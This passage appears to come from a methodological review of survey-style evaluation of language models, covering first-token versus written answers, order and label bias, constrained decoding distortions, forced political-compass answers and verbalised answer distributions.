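Wang and colleagues used 414 questions about public issues from the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had turned into prompts. They asked six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. A classifier assigned each written reply to an option or to a refusal, and the researchers compared that label with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability.

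The prompts used four levels of instruction. The loosest told the model to select one of the listed options. The next asked it to give only a single letter, and the third told it to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed the format with a dummy question ending in "Answer: C".

In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch between first token and written answer fell from 66.2 per cent for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, to 13.3 per cent for the largest, with 70 billion. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Refusals explained a good part of the mismatch, but a considerable share of cases involved no refusal. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4 per cent of the time, and the largest less than 10 per cent.

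The dummy question worsened the mismatch between first tokens and written answers for five of the six models. With it, the largest Llama 2 model's first token was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent when the instruction asked it to start with a letter. The researchers had shuffled the options, so the model's opinions could not explain such a strong preference for one letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first tokens and the written answers shifted towards A and B. Example answers are a common way to show a model the format of a knowledge test, but on an opinion question they can also influence which option it chooses.

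These percentages come from 2023 models and are out of date, but they still matter for interpreting older studies. Many of those studies inferred opinions from the first tokens of similar models without checking any written replies.

### What is left when order and label effects cancel out

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examined how much a model's first-token distribution depends on the question. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, to 43 models, from small base models to GPT-4. The questions covered subjects such as sex, health insurance, education and income. They then compared the results with about 3.2 million census records.

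With the options in their usual order, the models' answers depended more on which model was answering than on the question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. But a given model spread its probability over the options about as widely for one question as for the other.

The researchers then presented the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders where there were too many. For $K$ options, they measured the preference for the letter A as

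$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{the model chooses label A}) - \frac{1}{K}$$

A model that responds only to content has an A-bias of 0, because each answer is labeled A equally often. All 43 models showed substantial A-bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer and remained after post-training.

Averaging each option's share over all the orders cancels such preferences. After this adjustment, the base models gave nearly equal shares to all the options on every question. That is easy to misread as balanced opinion. Suppose a model gives the letters fixed probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ regardless of what they stand for. Over all orders, each option spends the same amount of time at each letter, so its average share is

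$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_j = \frac{1}{K}$$

If the shares of 80, 14, 3 and 3 per cent in the tap-water example came entirely from the letters, the adjustment would change each share to 25 per cent. The distance from the human answers would fall from 0.35 to 0.25, even though the model's answers had nothing to do with water.

Post-trained models' answers moved further from equal shares, but not reliably towards the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its adjusted answers were nearer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

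This undermines some claims about whose opinions models share. Suppose one group splits 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent on the tap-water question and another splits 70, 15, 10 and 5. A model that gives equal shares is at a distance of 0.05 from the first group and 0.45 from the second. A study could conclude that the model represents the first group, when it has measured only how evenly each group's answers are spread.

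Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic, and that they represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Within their demographic categories, the groups closest to the models had the most evenly divided answers, and the poorly represented groups had the least evenly divided. Order and label effects could also explain the finding that some post-trained models had shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy people.

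One objection to the census test is that a model has no sex or health insurance, and with no persona in the prompt it's unclear what a good answer would be. The objection matters less for the reanalysis of the opinion surveys, where the same pattern appeared. However, three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models, departed from the pattern before the adjustment. The result is therefore strongest for base models and small models, and it doesn't show that every model's opinions are noise. But researchers who claim that a model shares a group's views need to compare its answers with an equal split across the options, and to present the options in more than one order.

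### Whether written answers are more stable

Written answers may be a steadier measure than first tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Look at the Text* by adding typos, swapping letters and words, and shuffling the options in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option knowledge questions. The table compares their results for shuffled options with those for opinion questions from *My Answer is C*. In both cases, the prompt told the model to give a single letter. The numbers are entropies, where 0 means a model gave the same answer every time and higher values mean its answers varied more.

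| Model | Opinions, first token | Opinions, written | Knowledge, first token | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Gemma 7B | – | – | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.48 | 0.61 | – | – |

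Written answers were much steadier than first tokens for Gemma and the two smaller Llama models, but only slightly steadier, or no steadier, for most of the others. On the knowledge questions, the advantage tended to be larger for models whose first token and written answer disagreed more often. They disagreed 56.8 per cent of the time for Gemma, 51.4 and 35.3 per cent for the two Llama models, and 10.2 per cent for Mistral. Where they disagreed more than half the time, written answers showed less letter bias than first tokens, even after the first tokens were corrected with PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each letter and divides it out.

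Part of the gap comes from reading the wrong token. The Llama 2 models always began their responses with a space, and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead helped a little, but written answers were still steadier.

Refusals probably explain another part. A model that refuses a question whatever order the options are in has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, so *Look at the Text* records no letter bias for its written answers there. On the opinion questions, the same model had the highest refusal rate and the lowest entropy in its written answers, so some of that consistency comes from repeatedly refusing to answer.

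Shen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about written answers. They compared first-token probabilities, the perplexity of whole options, and written answers on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They varied the style of the prompt, reversed the options, and replaced the letters with other labels such as 0 to 3. All three methods gave substantially different results when the format changed. Across prompt styles, neither written answers nor first tokens were consistently steadier than the other. When the order or labels changed, written answers were steadier only in the Llama and Qwen families.

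The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which could help explain this. A model that knows the answer to a knowledge question can give it whatever order the options are in, but a question about values has no right answer to keep the model's choice steady. However, *My Answer is C* also used opinion questions and still found written answers steadier in five of six models, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

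Sampling is another likely cause. *Look at the Text* used greedy decoding, while Shen and colleagues drew ten written answers at a temperature of 1. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Two sets of ten draws from the same prompt would then have different majority answers about 39 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. This sampling noise, which first-token probabilities don't have, would look like sensitivity to the prompt in a comparison of prompt styles.

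The studies also treat unusable replies differently. *Look at the Text* gives refusals their own category, so a repeated refusal counts as a stable answer. Shen and colleagues divide a reply with no valid option equally among all the options. The first method makes written answers look steadier, though neither is wrong.

Shen and colleagues found that perplexity was the most stable of the three methods. However, correcting for the length of the options can push their shares towards equality, which makes the method look robust because the shares hardly move. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always returned equal shares would be perfectly stable but meaningless, so they also tested whether naming a country in the prompt moved the answers closer to that country's. For most models, first-token probabilities improved the most, while in some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the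 written answers barely changed. A method that is more sensitive to irrelevant changes can therefore also be more sensitive to relevant ones.

### Newer models

Refusals and preambles have become rarer where researchers ask for a short answer. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 refused 195 of 82,935 requests for a rating (0.24 per cent), and three other models returned only a number every time. Some of GPT-5's refusals included a number within the scale, but as a general estimate rather than one for the society in question. A script that searches replies for a digit would count these refusals as answers. Refusals may be more common on political questions, many of which are more contentious than questions about everyday norms.

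Scoring a model by the first-token probabilities of the answer labels can also give nearly the same result as scoring it by the token it generates. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, Llama 3.3 70B was right 71 per cent of the time by the label probabilities and 70 per cent by the generated token. The generated-token score would have been far lower if the model had often begun with "Sure" instead of a label.

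Order and label effects have lasted longer, and they vary by model:

- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, found mostly small order effects, and 82.7 per cent of question and model pairs gave the same answer in all 33 runs. GPT-5-mini was the exception. It leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, and towards the last-listed by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect.
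- *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) simulated survey respondents with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the order of the answers alone produced a fourfold difference in one bias score for Mistral 7B.
- Some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no" on questions of logic, as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports.

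For GPT-5-mini, the direction of the order effect depended on how the researchers asked for the answer, so a correction estimated in one format could make the results in another worse. Researchers also can't assume that models share the order effects known from human surveys. The same paper on logic cites Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions and found that the models generally didn't reproduce human response biases.

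### How to check a first-token result

The first check is the total probability the model puts on the valid labels. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly scoring can fail without this check. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with five numbers to choose from. Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question. In one test, the five numbers together had a typical probability of around $10^{-15}$, yet rescaling still produced a normal-looking forecast.

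Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating readers who answered correctly from those who didn't. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct reader gets a higher forecast than an incorrect one, was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62. The same failure can occur in survey prompts when a persona includes earlier questions with their own answer instructions.

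Guo and colleagues treat a total below 0.5 as a warning, but the probabilities can still be informative when the total is low. In another of their tests, the words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet their rescaled values helped to identify correct answers. Forecasts can also be poor when the total is high. With the opening phrase in place, their squared error was still slightly higher than if every answer had been 50 per cent. Researchers should also check that each option starts with a different token in the actual prompt, because in Phi-3 all five numbers began with the same token. Shen and colleagues found that reading "A" with a leading space instead of without one could change more than half of the answers.

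Researchers can next let the model finish its replies to a sample of the questions and compare them with the first-token choices. It helps to report refusals separately from replies that chose a different option, because the remedies differ. Supplying the opening phrase of the reply may fix a mismatch caused by a preamble, but if the model would have refused, forcing it to choose a letter produces an answer it would not have given.

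Then come reversed order and swapped labels. Suppose the tap-water options run from "not at all confident" at A to "very confident" at D, and the model now gives the letters 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. The two orders compare as follows:

| Answer | Original order | Reversed order | Average | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 80 | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Somewhat confident | 14 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
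| Not very confident | 3 | 20 | 11.5 | 15 |
| Not at all confident | 3 | 60 | 31.5 | 10 |

The model chose A in both orders, so the average matches the human share of "very confident" exactly only by accident. The average is also closer to the human answers than equal shares are, at a distance of 0.22. A study should report the result for each order as well as the average.

Reversing the order of the options changes both the position and the letter of most answers. Replacing the letters A to D with the numbers 1 to 4, without reordering the options, changes only the labels. If the answers' shares change in the second test, the labels are at least partly responsible.

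Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, offer a more exact diagnosis that needs no correct answers and so suits opinion questions. The researcher rotates the options until each has stood at every letter once. The flip rate $FL$ is the fraction of questions on which the chosen option changes. If $f$ is the share of all choices that fall on each letter, and $g$ the same share among the questions that flip, then

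$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = FL \times \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

where SD is the standard deviation across letters. The same overall bias can thus come from many answers that change with a slight lean towards some letters, or from a few that change with a strong lean.

The distinction matters because the remedies work on different factors. In tests of 41 models on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, dividing out letter preferences reduced the lean but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so fewer flips don't show that the answers are better.

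Reversing the options on an ordered scale swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference for earlier or later letters but not one for the middle letters. A model that favours B and C will look moderate in either order. Rotating the options exposes this preference, though it makes the scale start partway through.

All these checks except the first also work on written answers. Didenko and colleagues note that when a service returns only text, changing the order of the options is the only one of these corrections still available.

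## Forcing the answer into a fixed format

Researchers can constrain a model's output by instructing it to give one of the listed answers and nothing else, or by using constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. *QSTN* makes constrained decoding an optional addition to the instruction, while Ahnert and colleagues always used both.

Telling a model to use a format makes valid replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick asked six downloadable models to answer in formats such as JSON, a standard way to write data as named fields. The replies followed the format 55.7 per cent of the time with instructions alone and 92.2 per cent when constrained decoding also blocked invalid output. Constrained decoding can still fail if a reply reaches the length limit before it is complete, as Dang,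 Song and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), but this rarely happens with short survey answers.

### How blocking changes the shares

Let $h$ be the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, $\pi(z \mid h)$ the model's probability for the next token $z$, and $A(h)$ the set of tokens that can still lead to a valid answer. Constrained decoding gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

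$$q(z \mid h) = \frac{\pi(z \mid h)}{\alpha(h)} \ \text{ for } z \in A(h), \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} \pi(a \mid h)$$

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) use the term "feasible mass", written $\alpha(h)$, for the probability that lay on valid tokens before the software blocked the others. In the earlier tap-water example, the feasible mass for single letters is the total of 0.70.

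Most answers take several tokens, and the software rescales at each one. If $P$ is the model's own probability of writing a whole answer, the probability after blocking is

$$Q(\text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer})}{\prod_t \alpha(h_t)}$$

The shares of the options stay in proportion only if this product is the same for all of them.

Suppose a satisfaction survey accepts only two answers, "Very satisfied" and "Dissatisfied". The model begins with "Very" half the time and gives the complete answer "Dissatisfied" the other half. After "Very", it continues with "satisfied" 20 per cent of the time and "dissatisfied" 80 per cent of the time, but the survey doesn't accept "Very dissatisfied".

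| | Very satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of the whole answer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share after rescaling whole answers | 17% | 83% |
| Product of the feasible masses | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Share after blocking step by step | 50% | 50% |

The software allows "Very" because a valid answer starts with that word. It then blocks "dissatisfied", so the model can only continue with "satisfied". Most of the replies that began with "Very" would have expressed strong dissatisfaction, but the data file records them as "Very satisfied".

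*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from programming in which a model had to complete a command that computes the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer existed in that version of the software. Its second choice was valid and had a probability of 19.21 per cent, while `matrix_power`, which does something else, had 0.20 per cent. Constrained decoding raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70 per cent, because the model had already written "matrix" when the decoder blocked "rank", and nearly all the remaining options were bad.

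Dang and colleagues describe the simplest unbiased alternative, rejection sampling, in which the model answers freely and the researcher discards invalid replies and draws again. This is impractical for complicated formats, where almost no free reply is valid, but often practical for a survey question. In the satisfaction example, 60 per cent of free replies are valid, so 100 usable answers take about 167 draws. A researcher who can see token probabilities can use even less computation by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each option and rescaling the products to sum to one.

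The distortion disappears when each option is a single token, because the probabilities are then rescaled only once. Wrapping the letter in JSON doesn't reintroduce the distortion, because the opening tokens are the same for every option and rescaling them affects all options equally. At temperature 1, this kind of constrained output is therefore the first-token method with sampling noise added, and it needs the same checks for letter and position preferences.

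### Choices within the format

Ahnert and colleagues had the models reply in JSON with a single field, `answer_option`, which the software restricted to the valid options for that question.

Having the model answer with a letter avoids the step-by-step distortion, but the model can favor certain letters regardless of the options they stand for. Using the full text of the options avoids this problem but can introduce the distortion. Ahnert and colleagues found that letters lowered macro F1 by 0.042 compared with full text on the 2016 American vote, averaged over all their elicitation methods. The difference was not significant on their other three surveys. Full text is therefore a reasonable default, provided the options begin with different words or the researcher checks for distortion.

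The name of a JSON field can also affect the answer, because the model writes the name first and continues from it. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed the name of one field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, keeping the prompt and the rest of the format the same. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3 to 89.1 per cent and lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5 to 48.5 per cent. When the prompt used the longer name as well, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.5 per cent. Le did not test opinion questions, but a field called "honest_opinion" could plausibly draw a different answer from one called "predicted_answer", so a study should report its field names.

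If the format includes a field for reasoning, the reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first, though a justification written afterwards can still be worth reading. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo join the last letters of several words, using a JSON mode that guaranteed valid JSON but not the order of the fields. Every reply gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have helped. Ahnert and colleagues put the reasoning field first in one of their methods.

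The researcher also has to decide whether the list of options includes "don't know" or a refusal. Suppose the tap-water question accepts only the full text of its four options. The model starts 60 per cent of its replies with "Very" or "Somewhat", always followed by "confident", and 40 per cent with "Not". Three quarters of the replies that start with "Not" would have continued with "sure". Blocking "sure" turns those into "not very confident" or "not at all confident", so 40 per cent of the simulated respondents appear to distrust their water. If the model answered freely and the researcher kept only the valid answers, the figure would be 14 per cent. Adding "not sure" to the list gives 10 per cent distrust and 30 per cent undecided.

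If the human survey didn't offer answers such as "not sure", letting the model give them means the human and model response shares cover different options. The researcher can report the rate of "not sure" separately and compare the remaining shares, as Santurkar and colleagues did with refusals.

### Whether the format makes answers worse

Tam and colleagues started the debate about whether strict formats harm a model's performance. They compared free text, format instructions and JSON mode on several models. JSON mode usually did worst on reasoning tasks, but it was competitive and sometimes best on classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was much better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduces mistakes in choosing one. Choosing from a short list of survey options looks more like classification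 than mathematics.

The 2026 studies differ on what causes the harm on reasoning tasks. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of blocking tokens that would break it. Across six downloadable models, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking lowered it by a further 1.6. The effect was significant for 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them it already appeared with the request alone.

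*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. Asking for JSON had a small or beneficial effect on all three models tested, while blocking lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Both studies included Qwen3-8B, which lost 9.1 points when asked for JSON on Lee and colleagues' competition mathematics problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* used 200 easier school problems, which may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues did not test the other two models, so the studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The results do show that the effect on one model is a poor guide to the effect on another.

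Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because the free and constrained replies used different prompts or formats. When the prompts and formats were the same, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation. They also prove that blocking can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the format permits that answer and the reasoning before it is fixed. This is because the feasible masses in the formula above are at most 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability.

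That is reassuring for a mathematics test but not for a survey, because the proof covers every permitted answer, right or wrong, and allows their probabilities to rise by different amounts. In the satisfaction example, blocking raises "Very satisfied" from 0.10 to 0.50 and leaves "Dissatisfied" at 0.50, so the shares are badly wrong even though neither answer became less likely.

Reddy and colleagues argue against blocking and propose letting the model write a free draft, then applying the constraint with the draft in view. In their example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format with room only for the answer. It gave 27, the value of 2x − 1, but with a draft it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafts raised average accuracy from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent. Some of that gain probably comes from having space to calculate, which an opinion question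 hardly needs. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the answer from the formatting. Applied to a survey, this two-step procedure is open-ended classification.

Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, did about as well or better when Lee and colleagues asked for a specific format. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on competition mathematics when software enforced XML, another data format, and it often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer. It had no such trouble with JSON, so JSON is the safer choice.

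None of these experiments measured shares of opinion. Constrained choices were among the best methods for accuracy on individuals in the political surveys of Ahnert and colleagues, so the losses on mathematics are a weak reason to avoid them. A stronger reason for caution is that a forced answer may not be one the model would otherwise give.

### What happens when a model has to take a side

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied forced answer formats using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues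 found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, and 10 of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

The researchers first showed ten models the propositions and the four options without requiring them to choose one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. A Mistral model had the highest rate of valid answers, at 75.8 per cent. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion. It argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. Most of these replies therefore had content that none of the four options could record.

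The next experiment added pressure in four steps. The mildest prompt told the model to answer only with the label, and the next insisted that it pick an option. The third said that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die. The models reacted very differently:

- One Mistral model gave a valid answer every time under all four prompts.
- The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time.
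- The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned losing a job or a death.
- The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts.

All this pressure came from instructions. Constrained decoding would have produced 62 valid answers from GPT-4 as well, but the results would not have shown that GPT-4 avoided taking a side when it could.

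Röttger and colleagues then tested the two models that complied best, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with ten variations of the question's opening words, such as "your opinion" or "your view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. On the compass, which runs from −10 to 10 on each scale, GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). The shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

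Finally, they removed the four options and asked for free text, such as a blog post on the proposition. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on at least 99 per cent of a sample. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model did the reverse on any.

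The free-text prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, so these reversals come from removing the list of options and changing the task, not from removing the pressure to choose. They all run in the same direction, which suggests that the models lean either towards agreement in the multiple-choice format or towards disagreement in essays. The experiment doesn't show which. Either lean would affect the political result, because the direction in which agreement moves the score depends on how the proposition is worded. About two thirds of the changes on the economic scale made the models look more right-wing in free text, and most of the changes on the social scale made them look more libertarian.

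Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format as a consistent basis for large comparisons and cites David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many political tests. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten phrasings. Forced answers can therefore show the direction of a strong lean, but they are poor evidence of a model's exact position and even worse evidence of its view on any one proposition. The models in these experiments date from 2023, so current models may refuse or contradict themselves at quite different rates.

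### Why one answer per persona narrows the spread

A simulation of a population usually takes one constrained answer from each persona, which need not reduce the variety of answers. Suppose people who resemble half the personas in the tap-water survey split 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent across the four answers, and people who resemble the other half split 30, 35, 20 and 15 per cent. The average is the human result of 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent. If the model's probabilities match both sets of percentages, drawing one answer per persona at temperature 1 reproduces that average, apart from random variation.

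Greedy decoding returns A for every persona in the first half and B for every persona in the second, so the simulated shares are 50, 50, 0 and 0 per cent. The total variation distance from the human shares is 0.25, no better than giving all four options equal shares. Nobody in the simulated town distrusts the water, although a quarter of the real people do. In the earlier variance formula, greedy decoding reduces the variation among people with the same profile to zero.

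Sampling gives a milder version of the same error when the model puts too much probability on the typical answer. If its probabilities for both profiles are as concentrated as they would be at a temperature of 0.5, the shares become 58, 29, 8 and 4 per cent, and the proportion who distrust the water falls from 25 to 13 per cent. Post-trained models often have probabilities this concentrated, like the one that gave the same answer in all 200 calls. Drawing more answers per persona doesn't help, because it only measures the same concentrated probabilities more precisely.

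### Close averages with the wrong structure

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured how much these choices matter. He gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. One prompt asked for only a number, and the other asked for a step-by-step justification followed by the number. He set the answer format through instructions alone, without blocking tokens, and used no personas.

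He ran each prompt with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. In each run he gave the model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and he treated each sampled run as one respondent.

Two of his measures treat each question separately. The mean squared difference compares the model's average answer with the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the model's full distribution of answers with the human distribution and is 0 when they match.

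The third measure, the self-correlation distance, looks at how answers to different questions go together. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across human respondents and once across model runs. If $r^H_{ij}$ and $r^M_{ij}$ are the two correlations for questions $i$ and $j$, the distance is, up to a constant,

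$$D \propto \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r^M_{ij}-r^H_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Greedy decoding gives only one simulated respondent, so the measure requires sampling. The table compares the English-language results with Americans' answers, and lower values mean a closer match.

| Model | Prompt | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | Divergence, greedy | Divergence, sampled | Self-correlation distance |
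|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral | Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | Reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
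| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Sampling brought the average answer closer to the American one in all eight rows. With reasoning first, Mistral's squared difference was 0.188 under greedy decoding and 0.022 under sampling. Germany and Iran, the most different pair of countries in the study, differ by 0.069, and the United States and Britain by 0.009. Depending on the decoding method, a researcher using the same model and prompt could therefore conclude that Mistral resembles Americans about as closely as some Western countries resemble each other, or that it is further from them than any country in the study is from another. Sampling also reduced the divergence, except when Llama 3 gave only a number, and this exception held in all three languages.

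Having models reason before they answer has a less consistent effect. Combined with sampling, it brought three models' averages closer to the human averages but doubled EuroLLM's squared difference. Under greedy decoding, Mistral and Qwen did much worse with it. A single greedy run produces only one line of argument and one number, and a different argument might have led to a different number.

When Mistral reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled, it had the best averages and distributions in the table. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the distances between pairs of human populations range from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were too strongly correlated, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans. When it gave only numbers, its averages were worse, but its distance fell to 1.17, the lowest in the table. When Llama 3 reasoned first,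 its correlations were nearly as strong as those of humans, at 1.70, but its distance was 1.29 because the wrong questions were correlated.

Averages and structure can improve together, as they did when Qwen reasoned before answering. Across all languages and countries, the correlation between squared difference and self-correlation distance was −0.66 for Mistral but 0.28 for EuroLLM. A good score on separate questions therefore can't be used to judge whether the links between them are right. This matters for anyone using simulated answers in a regression or to sort respondents into types, because both depend on those links.

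The study's design may account for some of the rigidity. Human respondents differ in age, religion and income, while the runs differ only by chance. Each run is also a single conversation, so the model can keep its answers consistent with earlier ones. Using personas, or a separate conversation for each question, might give a different pattern. Correlations from a small number of runs are also noisy, which adds to the distance.

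Libovický recommends having models reason before they answer and collecting at least 100 samples. His results support this recommendation for three of the four models. The squared difference took about 100 runs to stabilize, and the divergence took several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between one and ten runs.

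## Asking the model to state percentages

Single answers rarely show minority views when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. A verbalised distribution can include those views, because the model writes a percentage for every option.

### From the prompt to the shares

The prompt contains the question, the lettered options, a description of the person or group, and the required reply format. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for a JSON object that used every option letter exactly once, with whole-number percentages summing to 100 and no explanation. Ahnert and colleagues told their simulated political scientist to reply only with a probability for each option.

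Some prompts also include worked examples. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, showed models five questions with random percentages and told them to copy only the format. Changing those percentages hardly affected which countries each model matched best, and the countries' scores before and after the change correlated at 0.97 or more. The percentages the models gave in their answers may still have changed.

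Software then reads the numbers and checks that every option has one and that they sum to 100. Suppose the reply to the tap-water question is 50, 30, 15 and 10, which sums to 105. Dividing each number by the total gives 47.6, 28.6, 14.3 and 9.5 per cent, and an error this small does little harm. If an option is missing or the total is far from 100, the researcher has to ask again or record the reply as invalid.

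Greedy decoding is safer here than with single answers, because one reply holds the whole distribution.

Small models often fail to produce a usable list of probabilities. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for one, 57 per cent of its replies to the American questions and 85 per cent of its replies to the World Values Survey questions were invalid. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 40 per cent of the World Values Survey questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B never failed. Chen and colleagues capped replies at 100 tokens, which may have cut off some lists for ten-point scales. The cap is a less likely explanation for the failures on the American questions, which had at most four options. A study that drops invalid replies without counting them can lose most of its sample, and the remaining replies may not be typical.

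### Asking about a person or a population

The percentages can describe one person or a group. Chen and colleagues gave the model a profile and asked how likely "this respondent" was to choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the distribution of answers among all respondents who matched a description.

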